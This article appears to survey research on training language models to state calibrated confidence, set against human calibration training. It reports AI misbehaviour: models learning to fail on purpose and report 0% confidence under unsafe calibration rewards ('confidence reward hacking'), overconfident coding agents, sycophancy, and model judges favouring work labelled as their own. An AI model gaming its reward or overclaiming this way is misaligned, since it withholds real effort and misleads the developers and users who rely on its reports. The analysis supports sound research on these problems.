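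| Test questions | AUROC before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| College-level multiple choice | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 |
| New: common misconceptions | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| New: medicine | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| New: law | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The fall in ECE on mathematics is weaker evidence of learning than the rise in AUROC. The researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and the model got only 21% of the remaining test questions right, so it could have reached an ECE of 0 by reporting 21% confidence every time. Accuracy barely changed, so AUROC didn't rise merely because the model had learned more mathematics.

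Steyvers and colleagues then left out step 3 and trained the model to state the raw consistency score, so the confidence figures included no information about which answers were right. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the full method, but the ECE was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The other subjects showed the same pattern. The graded answers had corrected the scale, while the improvement in discrimination came from the agreement among the model's own answers, which requires no grading.

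RLCR's results on mathematics also suggest that the content of the training matters, not just the amount. Damani and colleagues trained one model with RLCR on 15,000 problems and gave another a short warm-up first. For the warm-up, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, checked 500 solutions step by step, and the smaller model learned to imitate the checks, none of which included a confidence figure. The model without the warm-up wrote generic analyses of its own doubts and had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, compared with 0.78 for the model that had the warm-up.

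The warm-up added very little data compared with the hundreds of thousands of scored attempts that followed. Like the art history lecture, it taught the model something about the material rather than about its own average performance. But accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was lower with the warm-up, at 44% compared with 51% for RLCR alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew.

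### How far the gains carry over

Both models that Steyvers and colleagues trained improved on medical and legal questions. Llama's AUROC on medicine rose from 0.54 to 0.71, and its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09. But both models became worse calibrated on questions about common misconceptions. Before training, they had answered about 80% of these correctly and been fairly well calibrated.

This may be the same problem that Kelly and Mandel found in intelligence analysts, who became less confident even where they were already underconfident. The models had practised on unusually hard questions and may have learned to report lower confidence in general. The ECE can't show whether they did, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

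Training on a single subject carried over less predictably to other subjects. After training on mathematics alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on the college-level questions fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but its AUROC on trivia fell from 0.75 to 0.71. After training on trivia alone, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 21% to 6%.

Gains carried over even less between stating a number and choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on comparisons, the ECE of its numerical confidence on the new subjects did not change on average, and its AUROC fell by a negligible 0.02.

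Training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC to 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law. Llama's numerical confidence also improved, but the model was slightly worse at comparing questions than after training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that joint training may help some models, though not all, develop a partly shared sense of uncertainty.

Among Kelly and Mandel's analysts, too, improvement in calibration on one task had almost no correlation with improvement on the other (−0.06), although both tasks were about city populations and drew on much the same knowledge. It is therefore doubtful that more practice on one kind of question would make people or models well calibrated on all kinds.

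### How little feedback is enough, and whether the gains last

A model may need far fewer graded questions than RLCR used. With 800 trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on trivia from 0.41 to 0.08. Adding the 4,000 questions on other subjects left the ECE at 0.08 and raised the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86. On the college-level questions and mathematics, the larger training set made almost no difference. The researchers didn't test how few questions would be enough, and the extra questions were on different subjects, so this is only indirect evidence that more feedback brings diminishing returns.

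People can change their confidence after even less feedback. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the correct answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. Five questions are far too few to measure anyone's calibration, so the people who lowered their confidence were probably reacting to an unpleasant surprise.

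It is less clear how long a model's gains last. They don't fade with time alone, but developers often train a model further, and a later stage that rewards only right answers does nothing to keep it calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which initially well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, the ordinary reward also made calibration on unfamiliar tasks slightly worse. But that model was badly calibrated to begin with, and neither they nor Steyvers and colleagues tested whether further training would undo the gains from confidence training. Until someone does, developers would be wise to measure calibration again after every later stage of training.

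## Whether lacking an ego removes the motive to overclaim

People who have learned to judge their own knowledge may still have reasons to overstate it. An employee may claim certainty to win an argument, then find it embarrassing to back down. Optimists expect such motives to be less of an obstacle when training a model, which has no pride or reputation to protect.

People tend to defend what they have chosen. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites Staw's 1976 research on people who put more into a failing project because they started it, and a 2000 finding by Mather and colleagues that people remember their own choices more favourably than the options they rejected. These findings concern loyalty to a choice rather than stated confidence, so they support the optimists' premise only indirectly.

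Pride and reputation probably explain only part of human overconfidence. The participants in the 1980 training had little reputation at stake in a quiz, yet on average they started out overconfident. Koriat and colleagues suspect that neglecting contrary evidence contributes to overconfidence. That neglect doesn't require vanity, and a model could have the same fault.

Concern for reputation also discourages people from overclaiming, because those who are often confidently wrong lose credibility. A model in training faces no such loss, so whether it overclaims depends largely on what the training rewards.

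### What raters and reward models prefer

When developers train chatbots on human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they would choose. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so any bias toward confident language in those scores would carry over to the chatbot.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this preference in the data used to train an openly available reward model. The raters did not favor emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", which appeared in 2.72% of the responses they chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. But they were slightly biased against hedges such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", which appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones.

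The reward model's preferences were much stronger. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The same researchers compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after training on human preferences. The earlier versions hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, and the later versions did the opposite.

Penalizing a chatbot for hedging is enough to make it sound certain to most readers, because they take a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, then asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

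Reward models can also reward high confidence figures directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of each response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the other, even when raters had rejected the response. This bias may not come directly from human raters, because the datasets used to train reward models rarely contain confidence figures.

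Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training a reward model further, so that it scored good responses higher when they expressed high confidence and poor responses higher when they expressed low confidence. Compared with ordinary preference training, using the corrected reward model with Llama-3-8B lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

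Their other method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence figure, scores the response alone and compares the score with a running average. High confidence then raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one. The method also lowered calibration error, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because the adjustment is proportional to the stated confidence minus 0.5. The best report is therefore always 0 or 10 out of 10.

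These studies tested models that are now old. More recent work has found that the tests developers use to compare models have a similar bias against admitting ignorance.

### Scoring by accuracy alone

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its AI graders are instructed to give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to responses that don't help the user, but 5 or 6 to fair responses with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

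The other nine benchmarks mostly give credit only for right answers, so they favour guessing, as the ordinary right-or-wrong reward does. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers, so even a student with no pride would guess.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once without being told how it would be scored and once with an instruction to always give its best guess.

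| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, says it doesn't know much more often, but this depends on the instructions, since it almost stopped doing so when the researchers asked for guesses.

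Accuracy scores also affect which improvements developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues had four larger models answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When the question stated rules like these, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

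However, the models remained overconfident even when told the rules. They declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but when the penalty for a mistake was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Nobody had trained them on these rules, so their scores are weak evidence of what such training could achieve.

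Scoring only accuracy gives a model a motive to guess, but not to state high confidence. A model could guess, add "10% confident" and get the same score. Yet when Damani and colleagues trained a model with the ordinary reward, which ignores stated confidence, it reported near-certainty almost every time. A model can evidently end up overclaiming because its training doesn't penalise doing so.

### Training to agree with users

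People often rate a response more highly if it agrees with them, so preference training can teach chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model might state high confidence in a user's mistaken claim, much as an employee might endorse a boss's bad plan.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to measure how much rewarding a model for agreement damages its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 point for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words expressing certainty earned up to 0.5 points more. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare this model with the original and with a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

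Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the one trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the one trained to agree. A difference at least as large as that between the original model and the one trained to agree would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo also argues that the sycophantic training left some damage that a statistical correction couldn't remove, because that model's ECE after correction was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. But the original model's ECE after the same correction was 0.060, which is worse than either.

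This null result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. The training was short, and the model had resisted the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo checked beforehand. More importantly, Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, rather than asking it to state how confident it was. Training could change what a model tells users without changing those probabilities much. Because the training also rewarded certainty words, any effect would have been hard to attribute to agreement alone.

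Models do give way too easily in some settings. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then passed on advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. The models in the study gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. The researchers didn't test whether training to please users was the cause, but the result counts against the idea that a learner without pride will respond sensibly to criticism.

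### Overconfidence with nothing to defend

If overconfidence came mainly from protecting one's own work, it should be weaker before the work starts or when someone else reviews it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, models that solve software problems in many steps by reading files and running commands. Three models attempted 100 difficult tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which checks each solution with automatic tests.

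Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before and after the work. The first copy could read the task and the existing code. The second could also read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), but it couldn't run the tests. In a variant of the second estimate, the researchers told the copy to search for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
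|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates were far too high even before a patch existed. The copies that reviewed finished patches were also very overconfident, though they hadn't written those patches in the same conversation. So attachment to one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

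One of the failed patches suggests another cause of overconfidence. It added a single plausible line to make a book catalogue return a missing identifier. An ordinary review put its chance of success at 85%. A search for bugs found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and the estimate was 25%. Kaddour and colleagues think that ordinary reviews mostly look for signs that a patch is right, and Koriat and colleagues suspect that people do something similar.

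Searching for bugs lowered every model's average estimate but didn't always improve its judgment. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the search made it more cautious without helping it tell the two apart. A simple statistical correction to its ordinary estimates gave better calibration than the search did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Both models seem to have become better at telling failed patches from successful ones, but with only 100 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

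Estimates made during the work were less consistent. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, 10 points too low. Claude's and GPT's confidence usually fell as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the attempt would succeed or fail. A steady motive to look competent wouldn't explain why Claude gives 17% for unfinished work and 61% for the finished patch.

### Whether models favour their own work

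Models might still go easier on work they recognise as their own. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as GPT favouring its own work. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. But both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. The results may simply reflect GPT's better patches and Gemini's more generous estimates.

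*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated quality from authorship more carefully. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, so none could recognise its own writing style, and rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. When the selections had no authorship labels, the remaining models showed no overall preference for their own.

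The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Selections labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled "other", and the gap was the same whether the labels were true or false. Most models raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

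Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote some insecure code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because the other study's 0.43 points is only about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7. Judging story selections also depends more on taste than judging the safety of code does, so a label may have more influence.

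The position of the work in the conversation had a larger effect. Khullar and colleagues had models write code patches and rate how correct they were. When they put a patch in the user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. Ratings rose mainly for patches that didn't work. AUROCs were much lower on the harder coding tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, where ordinary reviews scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

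Kumaran and colleagues found a similar bias toward earlier answers in Gemma 3 12B. When the model could see its first answer to a latitude question, it changed that answer 13.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% when they hid it. The effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. People show a similar preference for their own past choices, but a model may simply have learned from human writing that speakers usually stay consistent, so its bias need not come from feelings about its own work.

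None of these experiments tests whether a model becomes more or less confident when it suspects someone is testing it. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5-mini almost stopped admitting ignorance when told to guess, and that the calibration of the models Ulmer and colleagues tested changed between imagined social settings. In both cases the prompt described the situation, so the model didn't have to suspect anything.

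### What the missing ego does change

People can't forget that they wrote something, but developers can keep that information from a model by starting a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend doing this when a model reviews its own actions, because it avoids most of the bias they found. A new conversation won't remove the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in separate copies of a model, which has other causes.

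Rewards for admitting error should also work better on models than on people, because models lack an ego. A person may keep defending a wrong answer even when admitting the mistake would earn a better score, because the score doesn't make up for looking foolish. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't have to outweigh embarrassment. Damani and colleagues' penalty for miscalibration was enough to produce a model that often admitted doubt. Developers still have to make sure that other stages of training, such as those based on human ratings, don't reward overconfidence.

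But embarrassment also stops some people from bluffing when they could get away with it, and a model has no such restraint unless training supplies one. Bluffing harms users. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a chatbot gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 questions, then used confident and hedged language correctly for the remaining 30. In those 30, people correctly decided whether to rely on it only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people whose chatbot had instead hedged on five correct answers. A human adviser might lose clients over such a record, but the harm affects a model's training only if developers measure it and include it in the reward.

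## How a scoring rule can reward failing on purpose

A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain can't change the weather, but someone who gives a 60% chance that their own answer is right also controls the answer. If their score depends only on how well their stated confidence matches the outcome, they can easily get a perfect score by writing something that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

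Proper scoring rules don't prevent deliberate failure, because they only encourage people to report their confidence honestly for whatever answer they give. Someone who writes nonsense and states 0% has done that without trying to answer the question.

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking when a model does it. If a model happens to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence in a few of its attempts at a hard question, and those answers score better than its genuine attempts, training will make such answers more common. This can happen without the model having a plan or a wish to deceive.

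### When failing pays

Suppose the reward is just the Brier penalty. Someone who has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% loses 0.16 if they are right and 0.36 if they are wrong, so they earn −0.24 on average. Someone who answers wrong on purpose and states 0% earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, honest effort earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless p is 0 or 1, so even a person who is sure to succeed earns no more than one who fails deliberately.

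In RLCR, Damani and colleagues also give the model 1 point for a right answer. A model that tries and honestly reports its chance of success, p, then earns an average of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². That is 0.36 at a 60% chance and 0.01 at a 10% chance, while failing on purpose still earns 0. Trying therefore earns more whenever the model has any chance of success, and the average reward rises with that chance.

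Whether a model can gain by failing on purpose depends on how heavily the reward weights calibration. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty to improve calibration but still gives 1 point for a right answer. The rule is still proper, but a model that tries its best and reports its true chance of success, p, now scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is 0.12 at a 60% chance and −0.12 at a 30% chance. Failing on purpose and reporting 0% confidence scores 0, which is better than honest effort whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

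If a model states 0% confidence and its answer is right, RLCR gives it 1 point for the right answer and subtracts 1 for the miscalibration. Its score is 0, the same as if the answer had been wrong. With the doubled penalty, a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one still scores 0, so a model that states 0% does better if its answer is wrong.

Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR is safe rests on the same comparison. At any stated confidence c, the Brier penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The first penalty exceeds the second by 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so the one point RLCR gives for being right is just enough to offset it. If calibration had any more weight, a model could sometimes score higher by answering wrong on purpose and reporting low confidence.

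The logarithmic score is riskier because its penalties have no upper limit. A right answer loses 4.6 points at 1% confidence and 6.9 points at 0.1%, and the loss keeps growing as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward for being right can always make up for it. With a reward of 1 point, failing on purpose scores better on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

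Developers can fix this by clipping the confidence, which means not letting it go below some minimum, but they also need to make the reward for a right answer large enough relative to the log penalty. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was 1/202, or about 0.5%. At that confidence, the log penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by 5.3 points, so a reward of about 5.3 for being right would close the loophole. Tan and colleagues did the equivalent by keeping the reward at 1 and dividing the log score by 5.3.

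The repair also weakens the incentive to be calibrated. If a model with a 60% chance of being right claims 90% instead of 60%, it loses 0.09 points on average under RLCR but only 0.06 under the reduced log score. The smallest model Tan and colleagues trained was somewhat worse calibrated with the reduced log score than with RLCR's reward on all four datasets.

| Reward | Honest effort at a 60% chance | Honest effort at a 30% chance | Failing pays if the chance is below |
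|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | −0.21 | 100% |
| 1 point for being right, Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 | Never |
| 1 point for being right, doubled Brier penalty | 0.12 | −0.12 | 50% |
| 1 point for being right, log score | −0.07 | −0.31 | About 65% |
| 1 point for being right, log score divided by 5.3, with a floor | 0.47 | 0.18 | Never |

Tan and colleagues generalize this reasoning into two conditions for a safe reward. First, a model must get the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success. Second, when a model does this, its expected reward must never fall as it becomes more likely to be right. For a proper rule, developers need to check the second condition at only the lowest confidence the model can state. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it also does at every higher confidence.

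Their conditions cover more rewards than Damani and colleagues' proof does, because the extra reward for being right may vary with the stated confidence. They also cover any weighted sum of Kalai and colleagues' test scores over many confidence thresholds, as long as no weight is negative.

### What happened when researchers trained models this way

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with each of these rewards. One of their datasets was a modified version of HotpotQA much like the one used for RLCR. They called a question easy if it included both passages needed for the answer, medium if one had been removed, and hard if both had been removed. A model can sometimes answer the hard questions from what it already knows.

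| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR's reward | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR's reward with doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus reduced log score | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results closely match the theory. Rewarding calibration alone destroyed the model's accuracy. With the doubled penalty, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, where trying is less likely to be worthwhile. By the end of training with an unsafe reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting the question.

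The unsafe rewards appear to have worked best if we look only at the confidence reports. Over all difficulty levels, the model trained with the full log score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the model trained with RLCR's reward. But it answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 42%. A model can easily be calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all its answers are deliberate failures. Researchers who train a model to judge its own work should therefore report its accuracy alongside its calibration, preferably at each level of difficulty.

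Unsafe rewards did little harm on two of the four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of math problems, and the original HotpotQA keeps all its passages.

| Dataset | Accuracy with right-or-wrong reward only | With doubled Brier penalty | With full log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA, original | 65.7% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
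| HotpotQA, modified | 42.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |

The harm was severe only where the model would have got fewer than half the questions right anyway. That fits the thresholds of 50% and 65%, above which trying earns a higher expected reward than failing on purpose. But four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and it doesn't explain every result. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model got 32% right with both the ordinary reward and the doubled penalty, although giving up on many of those problems should have earned more reward under the doubled penalty. Perhaps the model learned to try on the easier problems and kept trying on the harder ones. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

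A newer and slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed a milder form of the same effect. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy on modified HotpotQA fell from 67% to 65% on easy questions, from 43% to 32% on medium ones and from 21% to 14% on hard ones. With the calibration-only rewards, its accuracy was 1% or less.

Giving up on a hard question isn't always bad. If both necessary passages are missing, many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is wrong four times out of five. Tan and colleagues show how to build rewards that encourage a model to give up when its chance of success is low, for uses where a false answer would do more harm than no answer. The problem arises when a developer wants the model's best effort and doesn't notice that it is giving up. A model that stops attempting hard questions during training also gets no practice at them, a concern Damani and colleagues raise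 about rewards for saying "I don't know".

### Why Damani and colleagues saw less of it

Damani and colleagues had already seen a collapse in two experiments. In the simpler one, a model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and had to predict the next, so it was usually unsure. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, an impossible result, with a confidence of 0. A model trained with a point for being right plus the log score gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right. A model trained with RLCR's reward kept predicting and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

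They also took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output after the answer, much as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, accuracy stayed at 62%. But the model's confidence was less informative than with RLCR (an AUROC of 0.53 versus 0.69).

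Damani and colleagues combined the log score with a reward for being right and saw no sign on HotpotQA that the model was hacking the reward by giving up. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, Tan and colleagues found a large effect with the same reward on similar training data.

The test may explain part of the difference. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test questions kept both relevant passages, so all of them were what Tan and colleagues call easy. This test would not have shown whether the model had learned to give up only when passages were missing. The test can't be the whole explanation, because the small model in the later study did badly even on easy questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model more than twice as large, and they suggest that hacking depends on both the data and model size.

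### Whether people fail on purpose too

People fail on purpose when they have enough to gain. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches, apparently to get easier opponents in the next round. But these players weren't scored on their confidence, so the case shows only that people can respond to an incentive to fail.

A confidence score could create the same incentive to fail on purpose in an ordinary exam. Suppose a student has narrowed a question with four options down to A or B, and the teacher scores only the student's confidence in the option they choose. If the student chooses A and states 50% confidence, they get a Brier penalty of 0.25. If they choose C, which they know is wrong, and state 0%, they get no penalty. A student who was sure of the right answer would gain nothing by doing this, because they could choose that answer,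 state 100%, and also get no penalty.

*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, a 1966 paper by the psychologists Shuford, Albert and Massengill, described scoring systems that avoid this problem. Students give a probability to each possible answer instead of choosing one, and at any level of knowledge they get the best expected score only by stating their honest probabilities. The student in the example would put 50% on A, 50% on B and nothing on C or D. Adding up the squared errors over the four options gives a penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a student who knows nothing and puts 25% on each. Students can improve their expected score only by learning more.

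Shuford and Massengill evidently expected students to adapt to how a test is scored. Their *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics* (1966) works out how a student should take a test under each of six major scoring procedures. Tan and colleagues trace the fix for the log score to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in the 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. They add that the paper covers a case much like a model's, in which the test-taker supplies the possible answers and gets a fixed extra reward if the right one is among them.

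In most of the human training studies, people couldn't improve their scores by failing on purpose. Participants in the 1980 training chose between only two answers, so failing wouldn't have helped them even if they could have reported any confidence from 0% to 100%. Someone who is 60% sure of one answer is 40% sure of the other, and reporting either number honestly gives an average penalty of 0.24. A participant who knew that one answer was wrong would also have known that the other was right, and could have scored just as well by choosing it. In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, the forecasters couldn't influence the events they predicted.

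The course Kelly and Mandel tested on intelligence analysts asked for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value. An analyst who knew nothing could still be right exactly 90% of the time by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. But the analysts weren't paid for their calibration, so they had little reason to do this.

So we can learn little from the success of human calibration training about how people would behave if failing improved their scores. A direct test would be to pay one group to predict their own performance on tasks they could easily fail on purpose, pay another group only to succeed, and compare the results.

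In everyday life, people often have a reason to succeed apart from the score. Someone who records predictions such as "40% chance that I finish this report by Friday" could improve their score by never finishing anything, but few people would, because they want the report finished. A model in training has only the reward to keep it from giving up, and RLCR discourages giving up by including a point for a right answer in the reward.

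### When a sound rule misses its target

A safe reward removes the incentive to fail, but training may still not produce accurate confidence. Tan and colleagues tested several rewards that meet all their conditions but differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. In theory, a model earns the most under each reward by stating its true chance of success. If training always taught the model to do this, the choice of reward would not affect calibration.

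In practice, the choice of reward made a large difference. On BigMath, a reward with very light penalties for overconfidence left Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence 18 points above its accuracy, while RLCR's reward left it only 2 points above. A developer could use this to correct a known bias, for example by penalising overconfidence more heavily in a model that tends to overclaim. But it also means a developer can't rely on a proof about the best possible behaviour to predict what a limited amount of training will achieve.

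Safe rewards can reduce accuracy too. On DeepMath, a model trained with one that penalises overconfidence especially heavily reached 26% accuracy, compared with 42% under the right-or-wrong reward. In new training runs on mathematics, *RL-ARC* finds that RLCR lowers accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These losses are hard to explain as deliberate failure, because neither reward gives a model a higher score for failing. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for hacking but doesn't prove that it happened.

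The training algorithm can also distort a sound reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene in a biology experiment would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The reward was the log score, which is proper. The model couldn't change the experiments' results, so it couldn't gain by failing. Yet with GRPO, a popular training algorithm, it became extremely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.29. Two other algorithms gave an ECE of 0.04 with the same reward and nearly the same accuracy.

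The cause was one step in GRPO. As in RLCR, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, but it then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. To see why this matters, suppose, as a simplified example, that an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model makes two attempts, stating 80% in one and 90% in the other.

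1. If the event happens, the 90% attempt scores better by 0.12 points.
2. If it doesn't happen, the 80% attempt scores better by 0.69 points.
3. The 90% attempt wins four times as often, but its wins are so small that the 80% attempt does better on average, by 0.04 points. The log score works as intended.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win count the same, whether it was by 0.12 points or 0.69. The 90% attempt now does better on average, simply because it wins more often.

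Repeating this pushes the model's confidence toward the extremes. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO ended up with 99%, the highest available figure, for everything more likely than not, and 1%, the lowest, for everything else. Without the division, the confidence figures matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. In the biology experiments, removing it reduced the ECE from 0.29 to 0.04. The people in the 1980 training didn't face this distortion, because their average Brier scores counted each confident mistake in full.

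Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues used the division, so it can't explain their results. Bereket and Leskovec didn't test models predicting their own success, and it is uncertain how much the division would matter there. In their experiments, every attempt in a group faced the same outcome, whereas a group of attempts at a question can include both right and wrong answers. The distortion should be strongest on questions the model answers the same way every time, because those attempts are all right or all wrong.

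## What a model learns when the grader or the measure is faulty

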